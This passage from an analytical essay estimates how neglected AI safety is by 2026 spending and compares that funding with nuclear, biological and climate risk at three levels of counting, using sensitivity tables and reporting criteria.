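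- **Governments.** The central value is the British and American institutes' budgets. The low value counts half of that, in case much of their work falls outside the problem, and the high value assumes that other governments spend as much again.
- **Company compute.** Sacra reports $18.8 billion of compute and infrastructure expense at Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be $28.7 billion. The central value assumes that 60% of this is for R&D, as in 2025, and that 6% of the R&D compute goes to safety. The low value cuts the R&D share to 30%. The high value assumes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend as much on safety compute as Anthropic.
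- **Company staff.** The values are 110 people at $500,000 each, 373 at $500,000, and 373 at $2 million.
- **Academics.** The values are the equivalent of 47, 172 and 660 dedicated researchers, at $500,000 each.

The second step is to change one component at a time while keeping the others at their central values. Using the low value for company compute reduces the total from $2,504 million to $1,988 million and gives a score of 3.4. Using the high value raises the total to $4,568 million and gives a score of 2.7, so the spread for company compute is 0.7 points.

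| Component ($ million) | Low | Central | High | Spread in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 708 | 1,108 | 1,852 | 0.4 |
| Governments | 46 | 91 | 182 | 0.05 |
| Company compute | 516 | 1,032 | 3,096 | 0.7 |
| Company staff | 55 | 187 | 746 | 0.2 |
| Academics | 24 | 86 | 330 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1,349** | **2,504** | **6,206** | |
| **Score** | **3.7** | **3.2** | **2.4** | **1.3** |

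The last step, adding up each column, gives a range from 3.7 to 2.4. The five components are unlikely to all be at the same extreme by chance, but their errors may be related, because someone with a broad idea of AI safety would probably choose high values for several components.

Company compute contributes most to the range because it is large and uncertain. The academic estimate is proportionally more uncertain, with a high value almost 14 times the low one, but it makes up only 3% of the central total. Better evidence about universities would therefore barely narrow the range, while a single reliable figure from OpenAI or Google DeepMind could narrow it noticeably. The audited reports that Lifland proposes would supply such figures.

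The central value probably understates company compute, since it counts only Anthropic's. The 2026 score is therefore more likely to be somewhat below 3.2 than above it.

### Which choices matter most

Doubling the total lowers the score by only 0.6 points and a tenfold error lowers it by 2, but few disagreements about what to count in a given year are that large. Growth in the total since 2017 has been much larger.

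| Choice | Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 spending or expected 2026 philanthropy | 4.6 |
| Unit | Staff or money, 2025 | 1.5 |
| Running safeguards | Leave out or add a hypothetical $5.6 billion | 1.0 |
| Who counts as staff | 1,100 FTEs or an assumed 3,000 people | 0.9 |
| Company compute | Low or high value, 2026 | 0.7 |
| Planned and multi-year grants | Central or high value for philanthropy alone, 2026 | 0.4 |
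| Academic discount | 80% or none, 2026 | 0.1 |
| Government budgets | Leave out or include, 2026 | 0.03 |

The $5.6 billion for safeguards combines the earlier illustrative costs of classifiers and monitoring. Including it changes the score a lot because it is more than twice the rest of the 2026 total.

The 2017 figure covers what organisations expected to spend, while the later ones cover what funders gave. This makes the first comparison inexact, but the amounts differ by a factor of about 200, so correcting it would hardly matter. Between 2017 and 2025, the total grew by an average of 68% a year, enough to lower the score by 0.45 points each year. For a field growing at that rate, using a three-year-old total makes the score about 1.3 points too high, an error as large as the whole range for 2026.

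The table omits the choice of problem boundary because nobody has published a breakdown of the money by type of AI risk. If a tenth of the 2026 total went to preventing loss of control, that narrower problem would score 5.2, two points above the whole field. The choice of boundary could therefore change the score more than anything in the table except the year.

The academic discount matters little here because the illustrative calculation includes only 859 relevant academics outside the organisations already counted. The discount would matter more if a tenth of the world's 90,000 academic AI researchers did relevant work. Without a discount, those 9,000 people would add $4.5 billion and lower the score by 0.9 points. With an 80% discount, they would add $900 million and lower it by 0.3 points.

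### What a lower score means for priority

Wiblin's 2017 total of 27 includes 8 for neglectedness. Replacing that 8 with 3.2 and keeping the other scores the same would reduce the total to 22.2, which would mean an extra dollar is about 250 times less valuable than in 2017. However, this calculation combines two changes that affect priority differently.

Adding governments, companies and academics to the philanthropic total accounts for about 0.7 points of the drop. Solvability must be measured against the same wider total. On a logarithmic curve, this raises the solvability score by about 0.55 points, which offsets most of the 0.7-point drop.

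The other 4.1 points come from growth in philanthropy. This growth may have really reduced the value of an extra dollar, because researchers have had years to take the best opportunities. If returns are logarithmic, solvability would stay at Wiblin's 4 and an extra dollar would be worth about a hundredth of what it was in 2017.

A scorer still has to decide whether a solvability score of 4, which means doubling resources would solve 1% of the problem, is right today. Researchers can now test their methods on highly capable models, which didn't exist in 2017. If a scorer thought doubling today's resources would solve 10%, solvability would be 6 and the total would recover two points. Raising solvability couldn't recover all 4.1 points, because that would put it above 8, the score for solving the whole problem.

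The curve may also have a different shape. *Against neglectedness* objects that the framework doesn't work for causes where progress does little good until all the parts are in place. AI safety could be one of them, if a safe system needs reliable training, monitoring and security all at once. Funding the last part could then do more good than funding the first, even though the field would be more crowded by then.

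80,000 Hours also doubts that problems differ as much as its scores suggest. Some scores imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, which it says it doesn't believe. The hundredfold fall since 2017 deserves similar caution, though its direction is more believable than its size.

### What a published count should state

Readers can adjust someone else's total only if they know which resources it counts, and that can change even within one organisation. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that 80,000 Hours had tried to include resources that might help solve a problem by accident, but found this impractical and switched to counting only those meant to solve it. A problem's score could therefore rise between two editions even if nobody had cut its budget.

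A useful count should state eight things. The right-hand column applies them to the 2025 staff survey that found 1,100 FTEs.

| What to state | Why it matters | The 2025 staff survey |
|---|---|---|
| Problem boundary | Decides which harms from AI the work must address | Unclear at first. Its compiler later told a reader that the technical work covered several risks, including misalignment and misuse |
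| Counting rule | Decides which work on those harms enters the total | Organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, as the compiler explained in a reply |
| Period | A fast-growing field soon makes a total out of date | 2025, up to September |
| Unit | People and dollars can give different scores | FTEs |
| Weights | Show whether some work counts for less | Every FTE counts equally, but the compiler guessed what share of some organisations' staff worked on safety |
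| Dual-purpose work | Can be larger than all the work done only for safety | No general rule |
| Exclusions | Show readers what they may need to add | Researchers at organisations without a safety focus, as the compiler acknowledged after criticism |
| Range | Shows whether the uncertainty could change a decision | None |

The survey is clearest about its period and unit. Its main weakness is that readers had to ask what it covered.

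The entry on dual-purpose work would be the hardest to complete. The compiler discussed researchers who split their time between safety and other work, but not how to count someone whose single project serves both. Westover and Sheffield say that even their detailed definition of capabilities work can't perfectly identify what will improve capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. A count can still give one total with the doubtful projects and another without them.

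The survey could also have given a range. Corrections based on readers' comments would put the total between about 1,050 and 2,200, and the score between 6.0 and 5.3.

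## Comparing AI, nuclear, biological and climate risk by the same rules

People often count the resources for AI safety more narrowly than those for older problems. The AI figure covers grants and staff devoted to preventing a catastrophe, while the climate figure covers all investment in clean power, railways and insulation. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* makes a milder version of this mistake. It puts spending on AI alignment at under $100 million a year and spending on preventing the worst pandemics at around $10 billion, about 100 times as much.

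A footnote to the article cites an estimate by Greg Lewis that greatly narrows that gap. He estimates that the world spends a quality-adjusted $1 billion a year on reducing catastrophic biological risks, most of it through work with other aims. On the neglectedness scale, $1 billion scores 4.0, compared with 2.0 for $10 billion. Spending explicitly aimed at the worst biological risks would be much less than $1 billion, and that smaller figure is the one comparable to dedicated spending on AI.

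For climate change, the mistake is larger. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. That is 3,700 times the $508 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, a gap of 7.1 points. ClimateWorks, a foundation that studies climate giving, estimated that foundations and individuals gave roughly $9 billion to $16 billion for cutting emissions in 2023. Counting only philanthropy for both problems reduces the gap to about 25-fold, or 2.8 points, so more than four points of the original gap came from the choice of rule.

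### Three levels

A fair comparison applies the same test to every risk. Three levels of counting cover most of what people want to know:

1. **Dedicated philanthropy** is private giving aimed at the catastrophic form of the risk: an AI catastrophe, a nuclear war, a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, or extreme warming.
2. **Stated purpose** adds every public or private budget whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk in any form, including smaller outbreaks and ordinary warming.
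3. **The weighted total** counts work aimed at the catastrophic form in full. Everything else in level 2 counts at one fifth of its cost, and so does related work that people do for other reasons. The weight is Leech's 80% discount for academics.

Each entry is a team or a budget line, because whole organisations often have several purposes. Spending that may increase the risk goes in a separate column.

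| Risk | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | May increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $508M (4.6) | $908M (4.1) | $994M (4.0) | $3.9bn at Anthropic alone |
| Nuclear | $42M (6.8) | $2.6bn (3.2) | $0.9bn (4.1) | About $119bn |
| Biological | $50M, assumed (6.6) | $35bn (0.9) | $7bn (2.3) | Unknown |
| Climate | $0.6bn, assumed (4.4) | Up to $900bn (−1.9) | $380bn (−1.2) | About $1,100bn |

The numbers in brackets are neglectedness scores. The 80,000 Hours table stops at a score of zero, which corresponds to $100 billion, but the formula can also give negative scores.

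The AI row uses the 2025 totals. Level 2 includes the safety staff and safety compute of AI companies, and level 3 adds related academic research. The level 2 figure is too low because it leaves out work on lesser harms, such as biased hiring software, which the level 2 rule would include.

### Nuclear risk

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) uses data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations. Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur then left the field after a final round of grants, which totaled more than $30 million from 2020 to 2023 according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*. Toma expected Longview to replace about $10 million a year of the lost money, which leaves the $42 million in the table.

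Annual figures vary widely around this average. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question based on the group's funding map, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. Multi-year grants recorded in a single year could explain part of the difference. Published estimates for 2018 alone range from $51.9 million to $83.7 million. Using the 2021 figure would raise the level 1 score from 6.8 to 7.1.

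MacArthur's exit removed $15 million of the $47 million counted at level 1, which raises the level 1 score by 0.3 points. At level 2, the same loss is about 0.6% of the total and hardly changes the score. Some effective altruists therefore doubt that the exit made nuclear grants much more valuable.

Toma would reply that private and public money are used for different things. Governments pursue national security, which can conflict with humanity's interests, while philanthropy pays for independent research, public campaigns and risky new ideas. If so, a government programme to guard uranium doesn't use up a donor's opportunities to fund an independent critic of nuclear policy, and level 1 is the better guide for that donor.

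Funding may also be low because other funders judged the prospects to be poor. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that private money had helped to end the Cold War. MacArthur's board left the field because it no longer thought it could realistically meet its goals for weapons-usable material by 2025.

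Many people are still applying for funding. In 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) and several other funders launched a joint fund of up to $10.2 million over two years. The first round drew nearly 500 applications, and Carnegie announced $5.44 million for 12 of them, or about one grant for every 40 applications. The number of applications doesn't show how many were good.

Most of Level 2 is one American budget line. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists $2.37 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a request for $2.39 billion for 2027. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. Verification accounts for €171.4 million of that, or about $197 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro, according to figures in the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme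 and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Most of the rest goes to nuclear power, medicine, farming and administration.

The IAEA's "total resources" of €759 million overstates its existing resources, because it includes €188 million of activities that the agency has not yet found money for. Even the regular budget may overstate what the agency can spend. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) put unpaid contributions for 2025 at €124.2 million, more than a quarter of that year's budget. By June 2026 the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

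The American budget line also covers very different kinds of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists the disposal of surplus plutonium, emergency teams for radiological accidents, and $766 million of research and development in 2024. Nonproliferation and Arms Control received $212 million. The 2023 budget also included $20 million for a biological programme.

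If level 2 included only that $212 million, the IAEA's verification work and philanthropy, the nuclear total would be $451 million and nuclear risk would look more neglected than AI, with a score of 4.7 instead of 3.2. That count is too narrow, because keeping plutonium away from terrorists and new nuclear states also reduces the chance of a nuclear attack. But much of that work has little bearing on a war between existing nuclear powers, so level 3 counts the $451 million in full and the rest of the American line at one fifth. It also includes a fifth of the IAEA's safety and security budget, which adds $10 million.

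Both nuclear totals leave out other governments' non-proliferation programmes and the diplomats who negotiate arms treaties.

### Biological risk

The level 1 figure for biological risk is the least reliable in its column. SFF gave about $2.6 million to biosecurity in 2025. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, received $10.8 million that year for a programme covering several catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder and also works on biosecurity, so the table uses an assumed total of $50 million. A total of $25 million would score 7.2 and $100 million would score 6.0, both well above AI's 4.6.

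For level 2, 80,000 Hours puts the US health security budget at about $14 billion and guesses that the world spends two or three times as much. The table uses $35 billion, the middle of that range. US budgets have since come under pressure. For 2026, the administration requested $708 million for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter biological and other weapons, down from a request of $858 million the year before.

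Many preparedness figures describe what the world *should* spend. Think Global Health's *Pandemic Treaty's True Cost* cites an estimate that achieving pandemic preparedness would cost $31.8 billion. That sum is close to the level 2 total, but it doesn't belong in the count because it is an estimate of need rather than of existing spending.

The level 3 figure depends heavily on the weight. With a weight of one fifth, $35 billion of health security spending counts as $7 billion. Lewis's estimate of $1 billion implies an average weight of about 3%, which is lower because most preparation for ordinary outbreaks would do little against an engineered pathogen. His estimate gives biological risk a score of 4.0, the same as AI and almost the same as nuclear risk. It deserves more trust here because Lewis looked at this field in particular, while the one-fifth weight comes from a guess about computer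 scientists.

The best-known comparison in biosecurity comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which says that the body responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Its support unit is still tiny, with five staff and an intern named in the convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The equivalent body for chemical weapons has about 500 employees, and the IAEA has about 2,600.

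Ord's comparison illustrates well how little governments pay for the weapons treaty's secretariat, but a secretariat does only part of the work on a treaty. Negotiating the pandemic agreement cost about $201 million, according to Think Global Health, of which only $5.3 million went to hosting the talks, including staff and translators. The negotiators' time and travel cost 37 times as much, and none of that would appear in a secretariat's budget. If the ratio were the same for the weapons treaty, whose secretariat costs $1.4 million, the total would be about $53 million and the score would be 6.6 instead of 9.7. The true ratio is probably lower, because the secretariat works all year and governments scheduled only 18 days of treaty meetings for 2026.

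Governments also support the treaty outside its core budget. The European Union has given more than €14 million, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* grant is 4.5 million Canadian dollars over three years, or roughly 1.1 million US dollars a year. That is about three quarters of Ord's figure for the secretariat's annual budget.

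More money might not remove the main obstacle, either, which is disagreement among delegates. At the December 2025 meeting, they couldn't agree on a programme of work. Yet CBW Events, which follows the negotiations, credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons, despite its weak institutions. The treaty's small budget is therefore a poor measure of what it has achieved.

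### Climate change

Climate philanthropy has no clear dividing line between ordinary and extreme warming. Closing a coal plant makes both less likely, while research on tipping points is mostly about the extreme case. The table is based on the assumption that 5% of the giving ClimateWorks counted, or about $630 million, is aimed at extreme warming. If the share were 4%, climate change would score the same as AI at level 1, and if it were 1%, climate change would score 5.8. Counting all the giving would give a score of 1.8.

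This large base also makes the field less dependent on any one donor. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that MacArthur planned to end its climate programme in 2026, three years after leaving the nuclear field. Even if that programme had spent $100 million a year, losing it would reduce total climate philanthropy by less than 1%.

A little over half of the $1.9 trillion came from private investors, so public finance was at most about $900 billion. Level 2 uses this figure as an upper limit because some of it is commercial investment by state-owned companies. If only $100 billion had a climate purpose, the score would be zero, still below the score for biological risk. Level 3 counts the whole $1.9 trillion at one fifth of its value because preventing extreme warming is not the main aim of either public or private investors.

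A stated purpose can change while the work stays the same. In the Department of Energy's latest budget tables, "Solar Energy Technologies" has become part of "Integrated Energy Systems". The solar program received $220 million for 2026, and the administration requested nothing for 2027. Any sensible rule would count the requested cut as a reduction in climate effort. But if Congress kept the $220 million under the new name, a scorer who relied on stated purpose might stop counting it, even though the same engineers were still improving solar panels.

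### Whether the ranking changes

AI safety ranks third at level 1, first at level 2, and is nearly tied with nuclear risk at level 3. Climate change ranks last at all three levels, though its rank at level 1 depends on the 5% assumption. The usual claim that AI is far more neglected than climate change therefore holds when all effort is counted fairly, but the claim that it is far more neglected than nuclear or biological risk does not.

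AI's lead at level 2 is also out of date. Excluding academic research, AI safety receives about $2.4 billion in the central estimates for 2026 and scores 3.2, the same as nuclear risk. At level 3, its 2026 score is also 3.2, almost a point below nuclear risk. Funding for AI safety has grown quickly, while the main American budget for nuclear non-proliferation has stayed near $2.4 billion since 2025.

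In principle, a scorer should reach about the same conclusion at any level, provided they judge solvability against the same resources as neglectedness. Moving nuclear risk from level 2 to level 1 raises its neglectedness score by 3.6 points. But on the logarithmic model, doubling only the $42 million of philanthropy would solve much less of the problem than doubling the whole $2.6 billion, so the solvability score should fall by about 3.3 points. Someone who compared nuclear risk at level 1 with climate change at level 2, and used their ordinary impressions of how solvable each problem is, would favour nuclear risk by several points only because the levels differ.

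That correction treats philanthropic and government dollars as substitutes. If Toma is right that they serve different purposes, solvability should fall by less, and the level 2 score understates the value of nuclear philanthropy.

### Nuclear forces that are meant to prevent war

Supporters of nuclear weapons argue that the weapons prevent war by making the consequences of an attack too severe. The Office of Management and Budget, which writes the US president's budget, calls the nuclear deterrent the "cornerstone of America's defense". Susi Snyder of ICAN, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, calls deterrence a "false logic" that requires people to trust their enemies with their survival.

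Counting nuclear arsenals as effort against nuclear war would lower the level 2 score from 3.2 to −0.2, because spending on them is so large. NationofChange's *Nuclear powers spend record billions on weapons* (2026) reports ICAN's estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states spent 32 times the United Nations' annual budget on their arsenals in 2025. The UN's regular budget that year was about $3.72 billion, based on figures in IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, so the arsenals cost roughly $119 billion.

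Read literally, the stated-purpose rule might count spending on nuclear weapons as work to reduce nuclear risk. The US National Nuclear Security Administration pursues both a "safe, secure, and effective" stockpile and the reduction of nuclear threats, according to the Department of Energy. But the same reading would also count an AI company's whole research budget if the company said it had to build the most capable models before less careful rivals did. Both arguments could be right, but accepting either means counting the source of the danger as work against it, based on a disputed theory about how rivals behave.

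The consistent choice is to put both in the last column and let the theory affect the estimates of scale and solvability. Someone who believes in deterrence should think nuclear war less likely, and so give the problem a lower score for scale.

Some items in a weapons budget can still count toward the main total. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) lists $82 million in 2026 for dismantling and disposing of warheads. Including it lowers the nuclear score by only 0.03 points. Missile defence, for which the administration requested $43.3 billion in 2026 and $85.8 billion for 2027, is harder to classify. Interceptors might save cities, or they might lead rivals to build more missiles, and many are designed to stop conventional weapons. Missile defence spending belongs outside the main total for the same reason as spending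 on the arsenals.

### Hospitals, solar farms and AI safeguards

Hospitals would treat pandemic victims, but people build them mainly for other patients, so they fail the stated-purpose test and could enter only at level 3. A flat weight of one fifth would count far too much of their spending. At that weight, $1 trillion spent on hospitals would add $200 billion to the biological total and lower its score from 2.3 to −0.6, although most of that money pays for births, cancer treatment and broken bones.

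The test for dual-purpose AI work gives a better answer because it counts what the same benefit would cost on its own. If a hospital costs $100 million a year, and a separate emergency ward that is equally useful in a pandemic would cost $2 million, then $2 million of the hospital's budget counts as pandemic spending.

The same rule applies to a commercial solar farm. Its investors want a profit, but the farm still replaces power that might have come from coal. If a dedicated climate project could have cut emissions by the same amount for a tenth of the farm's cost, then a tenth of that cost counts as existing climate spending. It counts even if the investors would have built the farm anyway, because another project can't replace the same coal power again.

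Solar farms may also make later work more productive, because manufacturers learn to produce cheaper panels as they sell more of them. This is a reason to rate climate change as more solvable.

Customers pay for the safeguards sold with AI products, as they do for solar farms, but these safeguards are more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney because they reduce a danger that the company's own product creates. People would normally count the filter as spending on clean air, so by the same rule the cost of running safeguards against catastrophic misuse should count at level 3. Counting one fifth of the hypothetical $5.6 billion for classifiers and monitoring would add $1.1 billion to the 2026 total for AI and lower its score from 3.2 to 2.9.

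| Case | Stated purpose is to reduce the risk? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Disputed | Separate column |
| Hospitals | No | Level 3, for the value of their pandemic capacity |
| Commercial solar farms | No | Level 3, for the value of the emissions they avoid |
| Developing AI safeguards against catastrophe | Yes | Level 2 |
| Running AI safeguards | Mixed | Level 3, for the part aimed at catastrophe |

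The rule gives the same result for the three commercial or general-purpose cases, but nobody has measured the standalone cost of their benefits. Level 3 therefore has to use a flat weight for climate finance, and it excludes ordinary hospitals. Lowering that weight from 20% to 2% would raise the climate score by two points to 0.8, still the lowest of the four.

### Whether AI gets more help from related work

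Todd argued that spillovers from related work should change a ranking only if they are unusually large for one problem. Dividing each level 3 total by its level 1 total gives a rough measure of how much other work adds to dedicated philanthropy. The result is about 2 for AI, 21 for nuclear risk, between 20 and 140 for biological risk, and 600 for climate change.

By this measure, AI gets the least help from sources other than dedicated philanthropy. For AI to match the nuclear multiple, its weighted total would have to be about $10.8 billion, which would require another $49 billion a year of related work at a weight of one fifth. Ordinary engineering that makes AI products more reliable might eventually reach that amount, but the academic research Leech had in mind is far too small.

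The multiples overstate the contrast in one respect, because much of the extra nuclear and biological work is deliberate government action rather than a spillover in the usual sense. The multiples also depend on the small, uncertain figures at level 1. If biosecurity grants were $100 million, the biological range would be about 10 to 70. AI would still have the lowest multiple unless the counts have missed a very large body of related work.

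### Currencies, secret budgets and mismatched years

Market exchange rates matter little for the nuclear total. Using $1.05 or $1.25 to the euro would change the level 2 score by only about 0.01 points. Differences in local prices matter more for climate change, since much of the world's solar and wind investment is in China. If half of climate finance went to places where a dollar bought twice as much, the effective total would rise by half and the score would fall by 0.35 points.

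Secret budgets could hide work that reduces a risk or work that adds to it. The table excludes spending by intelligence agencies, which track nuclear smuggling and foreign weapons laboratories. If secret work on preventing nuclear war and proliferation equalled the published $2.6 billion, the level 2 score would fall from 3.2 to 2.6. For biological weapons, the unknown column could matter most. The Soviet Union employed up to 65,000 people in a covert biological weapons programme, which it expanded around the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons.

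Public budgets can also have two correct figures for the same year. The Department of Energy lists $20.4 billion for American nuclear weapons work in 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation includes most or all of that additional money and gives $24.2 billion. The centre's figure of $87 billion for all American nuclear weapons spending that year is a budget request. Subtracting it from ICAN's worldwide estimate would be a mistake because that estimate covers a different year and may use different rules.

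The figures in the table come from different years. The AI figures are for 2025, most of the nuclear budgets are for 2026, climate finance is for 2023, and the philanthropic figure for nuclear risk comes from grants made before 2021 and a forecast. For budgets that change slowly, a gap of a few years might change the score by a few tenths of a point. Funding for AI safety changes much faster, so the AI figure is the one to update first.
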